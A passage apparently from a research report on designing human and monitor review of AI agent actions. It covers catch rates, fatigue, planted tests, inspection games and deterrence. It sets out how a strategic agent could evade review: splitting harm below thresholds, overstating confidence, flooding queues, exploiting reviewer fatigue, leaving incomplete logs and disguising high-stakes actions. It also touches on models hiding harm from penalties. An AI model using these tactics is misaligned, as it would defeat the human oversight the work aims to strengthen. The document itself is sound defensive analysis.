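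Anthropic takes ordinary users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many approve prompts by reflex. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would also refuse about 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous prompts. If they refused ordinary prompts about as often as users do, this suggests that people look at the commands, but not very carefully.

Many users have stopped reviewing commands. About 48% of those active on the command line had written standing rules that allow any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed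 and surveyed software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

If reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful actions they review, the stakes cut-off finds about 0.5 of the day's harmful actions instead of 4, and 54 units of harm instead of 400. The harm found falls from 245 units to 33 under the 120, 50 and 30 mix, from 156 to 21 under the uncertainty rule, and from 12 to 1.6 under the uniform sample. The order of the rules stays the same because the catch rate is the same for each. The order can change only if reviewers are better at catching harm under one rule than under another.

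### Why people miss rare harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. The reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each action and refuses it if the suspicion passes a threshold. The catch rate depends on how well suspicion separates harmful actions from harmless ones and on where the threshold is. When harm is rare, people raise the threshold, so they miss more harmful actions and refuse fewer harmless ones.

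A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless actions and the same curve, shifted two standard deviations higher, for harmful ones. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should refuse an action only when a harmful action is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely as a harmless one to produce that level of suspicion, where p is the harmful share of the actions under review. If half the actions are harmful, this threshold is 1 and the reviewer would catch 84% of the harmful ones. At the fleet's base rate of 0.42%, the threshold is 237 and the reviewer would catch 4%.

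| Rule | Harmful share of reviewed actions | Catch rate in the model | Units of harm found | Units found by perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 0.42% | 4% | 0.5 | 12 |
| Stakes cut-off | 2% | 17% | 69 | 400 |
| Uncertainty cut-off | 6% | 35% | 55 | 156 |

The uncertainty rule nearly matches the stakes rule because more of the actions it sends to reviewers are harmful. In practice it would probably do worse, since actions that confuse a model may also confuse a person. The result also assumes that reviewers consider missing a harmful action and refusing a harmless one equally bad. If they considered a miss 100 times as bad, they would catch 72% of harmful actions even at the fleet's base rate of harm, but would refuse about 8% of harmless ones.

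Experiments confirm the direction of the effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport baggage screening, reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At the lower rate, they also look at fewer objects before deciding and are faster to decide that an image contains no target.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate slightly. If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability p, a majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever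 p is below one half. If each reviewer had a catch rate of 13.6%, a majority of three would catch 5%.

The same paper reports a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images people saw were test items with known answers, on which they received feedback. In one version 20% of the test items were cancerous, and in the other 50% were. With the 20% version, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. The 50% version reduced misses and increased false alarms, even though the share of cancerous images among those that needed labels was unchanged.

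How the platform combined people's answers mattered even more. With 20% test items, nine pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues then asked for probabilities and used the test items to correct each person's answers and the group's average. This cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The group had been too cautious about calling cells cancerous. In one example, about three quarters of the images it had rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous.

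These results come from medical images, and 20% is nearly 50 times the fleet's base rate. But they suggest that an operator should ask reviewers how likely an action is to be harmful, not just whether to allow it.

### Reading the same action more carefully

When reviewers have a catch rate of 13.6%, the best use of the next review is often a second reading of an action someone has already reviewed, which would be pointless if reviewers were perfect. The first reviewer of a high-stakes action finds 0.27 units of harm on average. A second reviewer, if independent of the first, finds another 0.24, whereas the first reviewer of a medium-stakes action finds 0.014.

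Suppose the fleet's budget rises to 600 reviews a day. If three people read every high-stakes action and any one of them can refuse it, they find about 142 units of harm. If one person reads each high-stakes action and the other 400 reviews go to medium-stakes actions, reviewers find about 60. The true advantage of rereading is smaller because people tend to miss the same things. Letting any reader refuse an action also increases false alarms.

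Giving one reviewer better information may work as well as adding reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them malicious. In a typical malicious case, the agent secretly fills a file with data the user wanted to keep private, then asks to send it to an approved auditor. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

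| What the prompt showed | Malicious actions refused | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

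Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reviewers refused more malicious actions with the last interface than with the log, but the difference was small enough to be chance. These catch rates are much higher than those in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps partly because half of the actions here were malicious.

The best interface depends on the selection rule. In a random sample, reviewers catch about 20% more harmful actions per hour with the short description than with the last interface, because they get through twice as many actions. For the fleet's 200 high-stakes actions, at the same catch rates, they would find 180 units of harm with the short description and 303 with the last interface, which takes about 56 minutes longer. If they spent those minutes on quick readings of medium-stakes actions instead, they would find only about 9 more units.

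### When more review makes things worse

Attention also fades over time. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* found and fixed 28 of 71 errors that the automatic checks did not detect. They fixed 12 of 24 immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between, though that group had only six people. Asking reviewers how confident they are would not reveal the problem, because programmers rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where the error remained.

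Turan simulated what fatigue would do to an approval system. The simulation adapts an idea from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), in which a person's performance depends on how much work they have already done. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The capacity C is the number of reviews the person can do perfectly. Each review after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, the catch rate is 100% at the 25th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

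Turan applied this formula to the 125 coding-agent actions from the uncertainty test described earlier. Lowering the monitor's cut-off makes it allow fewer dangerous actions, but also tires the reviewer, who then misses more of the later ones.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to the reviewer |
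|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is therefore highest when some, but not all, actions are escalated. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and any curve that falls steeply enough would produce such a peak. About two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, unlike in ordinary traffic. The best policy still sends 80 or 90 actions to a reviewer who can handle 10 to 50 well, so the result doesn't support reviewing very little.

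Turan also reports that three language model reviewers, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This figure depends on the instructions the models were given and doesn't measure how much people disagree.

If fatigue works anything like this, the number of reviewers matters as well as the number of reviews. With a capacity of 50, one person doing all 200 of the fleet's daily reviews would catch 48% of the harmful actions among them, while two people doing 100 each would catch 76%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention.

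To find the most harm, reviewers should read the highest-stakes actions first, while they are fresh. But they would then catch a larger share of high-stakes harm than of other harm, which distorts an estimate of total harm. Reading in random order gives every action the same expected catch rate.

### How mistakes bias an estimate

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of what reviewers would report if they read everything. That differs from the true harm if reviewers make mistakes. Let θ be the true base rate, r the catch rate, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that reviewers wrongly call harmful. Then:

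measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term is the harm that reviewers recognise, and the second is their false alarms. When harm is rare, 1 − θ is close to one, so nearly every review could produce a false alarm. False alarms can raise the measured rate to many times the true rate, whereas missed harm can at most lower it to zero. Dobi and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.1%, a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1%, which produces a measured rate of 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

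If the fleet's reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, they will measure a harmful-action rate of 1.05%. The operator would report about 105 harmful actions a day, but only about 6 of those would be harmful, and the true total is 42. If the false positive rate were 0.36%, the false flags would offset the missed harmful actions and the operator would report the correct total, even though most of the flagged actions were harmless.

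Unequal weights make individual mistakes more noticeable. Under the 120, 50 and 30 mix, one false alarm among the low-stakes reviews raises the estimated number of harmful actions by 267.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, rearranges the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

With the fleet's numbers, this gives (1.05% − 1%) ÷ (13.6% − 1%), or about 0.42% using the unrounded inputs. The correction works only if the operator knows f very precisely. If the operator believes f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected rate is 1.2%, nearly three times the true rate. To keep the error from uncertainty in f to about a fifth of the true rate, the operator would need to measure f on roughly 880,000 actions already known to be harmless.

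Checking the alarms is much easier. With 200 reviews a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces only two false alarms, so a second, more careful reviewer can examine every action the first calls harmful. If that reviewer removes all the false alarms, f falls to zero and the correction becomes the measured rate divided by r. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate jumps, relabeling the sampled posts and asking policy experts to judge the violations that most influence the result.

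Misses are harder to correct because they are hidden among the actions that reviewers approved. The catch rate may also differ between classes or change over time. If agents become safer, reviewers will see less harm and may catch a smaller share of it, so the measured rate of harm would fall by more than the true rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure labelling errors on a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample.

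### Planted test cases

An operator can measure reviewers' catch rate by planting known harmful actions in the review queue. Airports have tested screeners this way for years with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of real luggage. The system notifies screeners when they find a planted item and records their catch rates. At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

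Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the combined images. About 34% of these images either had visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot these flaws instead of the weapons, so the 88% could overstate how well they would find a real threat.

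Planted cases can also improve the catch rate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays raised detection in the ordinary ones without increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggest that detection rose because Ts seemed more common, not because students received feedback. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Several other remedies failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

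In the fleet, ten planted actions a day would take up 5% of the budget. Under the 120, 50 and 30 mix, they would raise the harmful share of what reviewers see from 1.5% to about 6%. If reviewers caught 14 of the 100 actions planted over ten days, their true catch rate would probably be between about 8% and 22%. The corrected estimate of harm would vary by nearly a factor of three across that range.

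A low catch rate makes estimates much less precise, even if the operator knows the rate exactly, because fewer harmful actions enter the estimate and each needs a larger weight. The standard error of the mix's estimate of total harm rises from 307 units to about 980 at a catch rate of 13.6%, but only to about 370 at 76%. Improving reviewers' attention therefore makes the estimate more precise as well as improving detection.

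The planted actions also have to resemble the harmful actions that agents actually take. An obviously destructive command tests whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they would notice an agent cancelling a colleague's job. The operator could adapt planted actions from past incidents. It should change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic's vendor did, so that a planted action can't run if someone approves it.

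### People auditing a monitor

If a monitor catches far more than people do, it makes sense to have the monitor check every action and have people check the monitor. Claude Code's monitor caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but Ji and colleagues measured a far lower rate on ambiguous requests, so operators can't rely on either figure for their own traffic.

Suppose a monitor checks all 10,000 of the fleet's daily actions, blocks 89% of the harmful ones in every class and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 137 actions, of which 37 are harmful. The 9,863 it passes include about 5 harmful ones, which account for 66 units of harm.

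People need to audit both the monitor's blocks and its passes. Auditing the blocks shows that only about 27% are justified, which helps the operator relax rules that obstruct useful work. Only an audit of the passes can show how many harmful actions the monitor misses. The estimated number of harmful actions is the number of blocks, minus the estimated false blocks, plus the estimated misses. This is Zrnic and Candès's estimator again, with the monitor's verdict as the prediction.

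Harmful actions are so rare among the passes that uniform sampling finds few of them. Reviewers who made no mistakes and read 100 random passes a day would find a harmful one about every three weeks. If they drew those 100 from the high-stakes passes, they would find one every four or five days. The other passes still need a minimum rate of review.

Reviewers' mistakes are a serious problem at this stage. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 15% of the commands the monitor blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. The sample is small, but it suggests that people tend to miss the same harmful commands as the monitor. At a catch rate of 5%, reviewers who read 100 high-stakes passes a day would recognise a harmful one about once every twelve weeks. Audits of passes therefore need slow reading with full context, and planted cases of the kind the monitor gets wrong.

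Planted cases can also test the monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions for Anthropic. The monitor missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The monitor's instructions may also affect how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions said the error rate was 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief.

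In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine many automated verdicts with a few human ones. With few human labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable because it treats rough estimates of the monitor's error rates as exact. Their method estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, or about 30% when the method used separate error rates for cases where the monitor was more and less confident. The method introduces a small bias but reduces noise, and it assumes that the human labels are correct.

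Another weakness of sending people only what the monitor flags is that they may overrule it. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model decided which of an assistant's 18 actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven that went beyond the user's request, and people approved 46% of them. They blocked no more of these actions than people who reviewed all 18. Some approvals may reflect what people wanted, since most were happy for the assistant to phone the airport unasked.

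*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviewing some unflagged cases as well as flagged ones in a US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25.

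## What happens when the agent knows the review rule?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the fleet's agents behave the same way whichever actions people review. A strategic agent that knows the rule takes its harmful actions where reviewers are least likely to look. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests, and models seem to become more aware of their situation as they grow more capable. Even an agent that isn't told the rule may learn from experience which of its actions people block.

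### Inspection games

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources tries to detect violations by someone with a reason to commit them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point from an undetected harmful action and loses 4 points if a reviewer catches it. A harmful action does 10 units of harm unless it is reviewed, and each review is as bad for the operator as half a unit of harm. If the operator reviews everything, the agent behaves and the reviews are wasted, so the operator is tempted to stop. If the operator stops, the agent misbehaves, and reviewing becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. The operator reviews 20% of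 actions, so the agent's average gain from a harmful action is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 points. The agent acts harmfully 5% of the time, so skipping a review leads to an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units of harm, which is as bad for the operator as doing the review. The operator therefore loses half a unit per action on average.

Suppose the operator publicly commits to reviewing a random 21% of actions, whatever happens. The agent would then expect to lose slightly by causing harm, so it behaves. The operator loses only the cost of the reviews, about 0.1 units per action, which is a fifth of its earlier loss. It reviews at nearly the same rate as before, so the whole improvement comes from the commitment.

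*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves a similar result for an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The inspector commits to deciding at random whether to inspect in each period, with probabilities that the inspectee can verify. The best probabilities are the same as without commitment, but the inspectee now acts legally as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, the inspectee violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it intended.

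Both halves of that result matter for a fleet of agents. The operator has to keep reviewing even when the agents behave. Every review then comes back clean, and an operator under pressure to save money will want to cut the reviews that are keeping the agents honest. The operator also has to prevent agents from learning, by counting reviews, that the day's 200 have been used up. Drawing the sample from the whole log at the end of the day avoids this problem, because no action comes after the budget has run out.

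Committing to a review rule in advance isn't always best. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) study an enforcer who can either announce one level of investigation for all offences or wait to see how serious an offence is. If penalties are low, an announced rule deters very little. Waiting can work better, because offenders who expect a stronger response to a larger offence have a reason to keep their offences small. They assume that the enforcer can see the offence before investigating and can undo part of the harm. This is true of a deleted database but not of a quiet data leak, since nobody knows how serious the leak is until somebody has reviewed it.

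### The deterrence condition

Let g be what an undetected harmful action is worth to the agent, and let P be the penalty if a reviewer catches it, on top of losing the gain. Let d be the probability of detection, which is the inclusion probability multiplied by the catch rate. On average the action is worth (1 − d) × g − d × P. Harm doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

d ≥ g ÷ (g + P)

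If the agent's gain is g and the detection probability is d, the penalty must be at least g × (1 − d)/d. In the fleet, a uniform random sample gives every action a 2% chance of review, so with perfect reviewers the penalty must be at least 49 times the gain. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions they read, as in Anthropic's experiment, the detection probability falls to 0.272% and the penalty must be at least about 367 times the gain.

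An operator can also reduce the agent's gain from a harmful action, meaning how much better that action is for the agent than its best legitimate option. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how this gain affects the amount of checking needed. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules for people who can change the information the rule uses, such as loan applicants. In the paper's example, an applicant needs a better score to get a loan. Earning a credential costs 0.6, faking an income figure costs 0.3 and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. Being caught instead of accepted costs the applicant 2.

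If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so the applicant fakes the assets. At 40% detection, faking income costs 1.1 and faking assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Lower rates can also remove the advantage of faking. Detecting 20% of false asset figures and 15% of false income figures raises both costs to 0.6, the cost of earning the credential. If the lender raised only the asset rate, the applicant would fake income instead, at a cost of 0.4. If the credential cost 0.3 instead of 0.6, 5% detection would be enough.

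For a coding agent, the equivalent of a cheap credential is an easy way to ask for permission. An agent that can quickly find out whose files it may delete has little to gain from guessing.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that total welfare in their model rises with audit intensity only until faking is no longer worthwhile, then falls because audits sometimes flag honest people. They warn that finding the best allocation of audits becomes computationally hard when the number of audits is capped and people can cheat through overlapping combinations of features. An operator with a fixed review budget faces this problem if an agent can cause the same harm in several ways.

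### What counts as a penalty for an AI system?

Nobody can fine an agent, but during training P can be the size of a negative reward. If developers give a harmful action a reward of g when it passes and −P when a reviewer catches it, the deterrence condition holds when the average reward for that action is negative. The agent doesn't need to fear or understand the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this sense, for a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely.

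The model has a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. The solver gets extra reward for a persuasive but wrong answer, and keeps it even if the auditor checks. The solver therefore has no incentive to give a wrong answer when the audit probability is at least the extra reward divided by the gap between the rewards for passing and failing an audit. The auditor earns a reward for each error it catches, and loses reward for each audit and each false alarm.

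When neither side has reason to change its strategy, a larger penalty lowers the audit rate but not the share of wrong answers, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In the earlier example, raising the agent's loss from 4 points to 9 halves the operator's review rate to 10%, and the agent still acts harmfully 5% of the time. A larger penalty reduces harm only if something, such as a commitment, keeps the operator from reviewing less. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust the rewards throughout training. On programming problems, this reduced a small model's false answers by as much as 52% compared with their best baselines. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is well behind the current frontier, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would respond.

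A serious drawback of training on rare, large penalties is that most of them may punish harmless actions. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, a uniform sample of the fleet's log produces about two false flags a day and 0.84 correct ones, so 70% of the penalties are mistaken. A model trained this way can learn to do very little. When Agarwal and colleagues trained only the solver, it stopped attempting nearly all the problems. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a social planner who does bear it prefers milder penalties with more detection.

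The other drawback is that a penalty for being caught discourages detectable harm, which an agent can reduce either by doing less harm or by hiding it better. The training signal is the same in both cases. A fall in caught violations therefore doesn't prove that the penalty has worked, unless the count comes from reviews the agent had no way to avoid.

Operators have even fewer ways to influence an agent after training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that something is an incentive for an agent only if the operator can set it, it depends on verified results, and the agent uses it in making decisions. Threats and promises in a prompt fail this test. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, persuasive framing had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but this shows that the resources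 helped, not that offering them as a reward would. The runs measured task completion, so they don't show whether a threat could discourage harm.

Operators' one dependable response is to stop the agent. This can deter an agent that needs to keep running to achieve a long-term goal. But at 2% detection, the agent would have to value its continued operation at least 49 times as much as what it gains from the harmful action. An agent that doesn't care about being stopped won't be deterred.

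But ending the deployment after a caught violation limits harm even if the threat doesn't deter the agent. Von Stengel covers this case by setting the penalty to zero, so that a caught violation only ends the game. If all violations are equally valuable, the inspector should make every possible set of inspections equally likely. An inspectee who violates as often as possible will then succeed (n − m)/(m + 1) times on average, where n is the number of periods and m the number of inspections. For 10,000 actions and 200 reviews, that is about 49 harmful actions before a reviewer catches one. This limit depends only on the inclusion probabilities, the catch rate and a willingness to stop the agent. The operator can measure or control all of these, but may not know what the agent wants, which deterrence depends on.

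### Where harm moves under each rule

A stakes cut-off has the most obvious gap. An agent in the fleet can do up to 10 units of harm at a time with no risk of review. It can also split up a larger harm to avoid review, since one action that does 100 units of harm is always reviewed but ten actions that do 10 units each never are. Banks and tax authorities face the same problem with any published threshold. An operator can partly close the gap by scoring running totals, such as everything an agent has sent to one recipient that week, but the totals then need their own threshold.

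An agent can evade an uncertainty rule by overstating its confidence. If the score is the agent's own statement of how sure it is, the agent directly controls its chance of review. A separate monitor is harder to influence, but it usually reads text that the agent wrote, such as the command and the stated reason for it. The agent can also make harmless actions look doubtful. Because the rule sends people the 200 most uncertain actions, 200 harmless actions that look more doubtful than a harmful one are enough to push the harmful one out of the queue. Under uniform random sampling, adding 200 actions would only lower each action's chance of review from 2% to 1.96%.

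An agent can exploit reviewer fatigue under any review rule. If the catch rate falls to 5%, as it did late in the sessions of Anthropic's experiment, an action with a 2% chance of review has a 0.1% chance of detection, and deterring it takes a penalty 999 times the gain. An agent whose requests reach people in the order it makes them could save a harmful request for late in the day, or send a long run of harmless ones first. Shuffling the queue removes the agent's control over the order, and limiting how many reviews any one agent can use up helps against long runs of harmless requests.

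Under uniform random sampling, an agent can't lower its chance of review by switching to a different kind of action. But an agent that knows every action has the same 2% chance of review will choose the most harmful one available.

In general, an agent that knows the review rule will do harm wherever it gains most after allowing for review, and small differences can decide where that is. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may make false claims for benefits or credit from an authority that has announced how often it will audit each kind of claim. If one kind of false claim pays slightly more than the rest, everyone who lies will make that claim. The best audit rules in their model therefore come close to what they call equalised rules, which set the audit probabilities so that all the false claims in a chosen group are worth the same. The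 best rules are designed for the worst outcome that self-interested claimants could settle on. Under their assumptions, an authority that fixes its probabilities in advance does as well as one that adjusts them after seeing the claims.

### Two ways to plan for the worst case

We can use the same idea to divide the fleet's 200 reviews. We assume for now that reviewers catch every harmful action they read, that catching one prevents its harm, and that the agent knows all the probabilities and wants to do as much harm as possible.

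In the first case, the agent will commit one harmful act. If an action would do h units of harm and has an inclusion probability of q, the expected harm is h × (1 − q). The operator wants to make the largest of these values as small as possible. Call that largest value V. A high-stakes action then needs q = 1 − V/100 and a medium-stakes one needs q = 1 − V/10. Low-stakes actions need no reviews as long as V is above 1. With 200 high-stakes and 1,800 medium-stakes actions, the budget gives:

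200 × (1 − V/100) + 1,800 × (1 − V/10) = 200

The solution is V = 9.9, with reviewers reading about 90% of high-stakes actions, 1% of medium-stakes ones and no low-stakes ones. This is only slightly better than the cut-off, under which a single act can do at most 10 units of harm. An operator worried only about a single serious act, such as a ruinous payment, therefore loses little by using a cut-off.

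In the second case, the agent keeps doing harm until a reviewer first catches it, and then the operator stops it. Each act gets through with probability 1 − q, so the average number that get through before the first catch is (1 − q)/q. The expected harm is h × (1 − q)/q. To leave the agent no favourite class, the operator sets this equal to the same V everywhere, which means q = h/(h + V). The budget then gives:

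200 × 100/(100 + V) + 1,800 × 10/(10 + V) + 8,000 × 1/(1 + V) = 200

This time V, the expected harm before a catch, is about 191 units. The inclusion probabilities are about 34% for high-stakes actions, 5% for medium-stakes actions and 0.5% for low-stakes actions. On average the agent gets away with about 2 high-stakes, 19 medium-stakes or 191 low-stakes acts. Switching between classes doesn't help it, because the expected harm is the same whatever it does next.

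| Rule | Most harm from a single act | High-stakes harm before first catch | Medium-stakes | Low-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 98 | 4,900 | 490 | 49 |
| Stakes cut-off | 10 | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| Best for one act (90%, 1% and 0%) | 9.9 | 11 | 900 | No limit |
| 120, 50 and 30 mix | 40 | 67 | 350 | 266 |
| Graded by stakes (43%, 4.3% and 0.43%) | 57 | 130 | 220 | 229 |
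| Equalised (34%, 5% and 0.5%) | 66 | 191 | 191 | 191 |

All figures are in expected units of harm. The cut-off is almost the best rule in one case and the worst in the other. Under the cut-off, an agent that takes only medium- and low-stakes actions can continue indefinitely because no one reviews them. The plan for a single act has the same flaw for low-stakes actions.

The rules that give every action some chance of review all limit repeated harm, and an operator can get most of the benefit without the exact solution. Inclusion probabilities proportional to stakes hold the worst case to 229 units. The 120, 50 and 30 mix, which already had a floor for estimation, holds it to 350. The equalised rule also gives a good estimate, with a standard error of about 339 units for the total harm, compared with 307 for the mix, and about 65 for the number of harmful actions, compared with 77. But if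 the agents turn out not to be strategic, the equalised rule detects less harm, about 147 units a day, compared with 245 for the mix and 400 for the cut-off.

Under the equalised rule, splitting a harmful act no longer helps the agent avoid review. One act of 100 units has a 34% chance of review. If the agent splits it into ten acts of 10 units, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For a hundred acts of 1 unit, it is about 41%. Under the graded rule, splitting lowers the chance from 43% to about 36%, a small drop compared with the cut-off rule, where it falls from 100% to zero. This comparison assumes that a reviewer can recognise a fragment as harmful, which may be too optimistic, as the three-step data leak described earlier shows.

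The limit of 191 units also depends on prompt and accurate reviews. If people read the log the next morning, an agent can commit many harmful acts before anyone could catch the first. At a catch rate of 13.6%, even the best allocation allows about 1,600 units before the first catch. Stopping one agent also achieves little if a hundred copies of the same model continue the same behaviour, so one confirmed case has to trigger a check of every copy.

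### What to publish and what to keep secret

The calculations above let the agent know every probability. The one thing it must not know is which actions the draw will pick.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, tested this distinction in a simulation. A company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four rounds chosen at random. When the company knew which four, it reported honestly in those rounds, inflated the figure by five percentage points in the others, and escaped detection in all 30 runs. When the auditor kept the same kind of draw secret, a company that always inflated its figure was caught in every run, on average in the second or third round. A company that tried to guess the schedule was also caught every time, a little later. These are only two simple strategies, and detection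 has no consequences in the simulation, so the results don't show what a cleverer company would do. But the main result depends less on these details than on the logic of the draw, since a random schedule is no better than a fixed one if everyone can read it in advance.

The safest time to make the draw is after the agent has acted, because until then there is no result for it to learn from a leaked file, a delay or a change in how the system responds. If people review actions before they run, the draw should come after the agent has submitted the exact action, and the agent should not be able to replace that action afterwards. The agent can infer from a hold that its action was picked, but by then it can no longer change the action.

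Publishing the review probabilities makes the commitment credible, lets an outside auditor check that the operator is keeping to it, and supplies the weights for an unbiased estimate. Keeping them secret might add some protection for a while, but if an agent takes thousands of actions a day, the ones people block will gradually reveal which kinds they review, and models trained on those records could learn the pattern. A rule that depends on secrecy will probably fail without the operator noticing.

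A rule that adds reviews after a suspicious result can fail if the agent knows when the initial checks will happen. One of Burnat and Davidson's auditors started with two scheduled checks and audited every later round if it saw a suspicious gap. This halved the unaudited inflation by a company that always inflated its figure. But a company that knew the dates of the scheduled checks left no gap in those rounds, so the extra audits never started. An operator who increases reviews after finding harm therefore still needs a secret random sample to find the first case.

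An agent can also weaken the evidence instead of avoiding the check. In another of the simulations, the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. That widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to nearly 10, so a five-point inflation fell within it, and three of the auditing rules never flagged it, even in the rounds they checked. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught the company at the first audit, though it would also have flagged an honest company with few cases. An agent can do the same by taking actions that leave incomplete logs. If reviewers give such actions the benefit of the doubt, the agent gains from leaving less evidence, so a missing record should make a review more likely and never count as a clean result.

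### Scores that the agent can influence

Making the review probabilities public is safe only if the agent can't change which probability applies to its action. If it can make a high-stakes action look low-stakes, that action's chance of review under the equalised rule falls from 34% to 0.5%, and the expected harm before a first catch rises from 191 units to about 19,100. That is nearly four times the 4,900 units expected under a uniform random sample. If agents can freely disguise their actions, the operator is better off ignoring the score and sampling uniformly at random.

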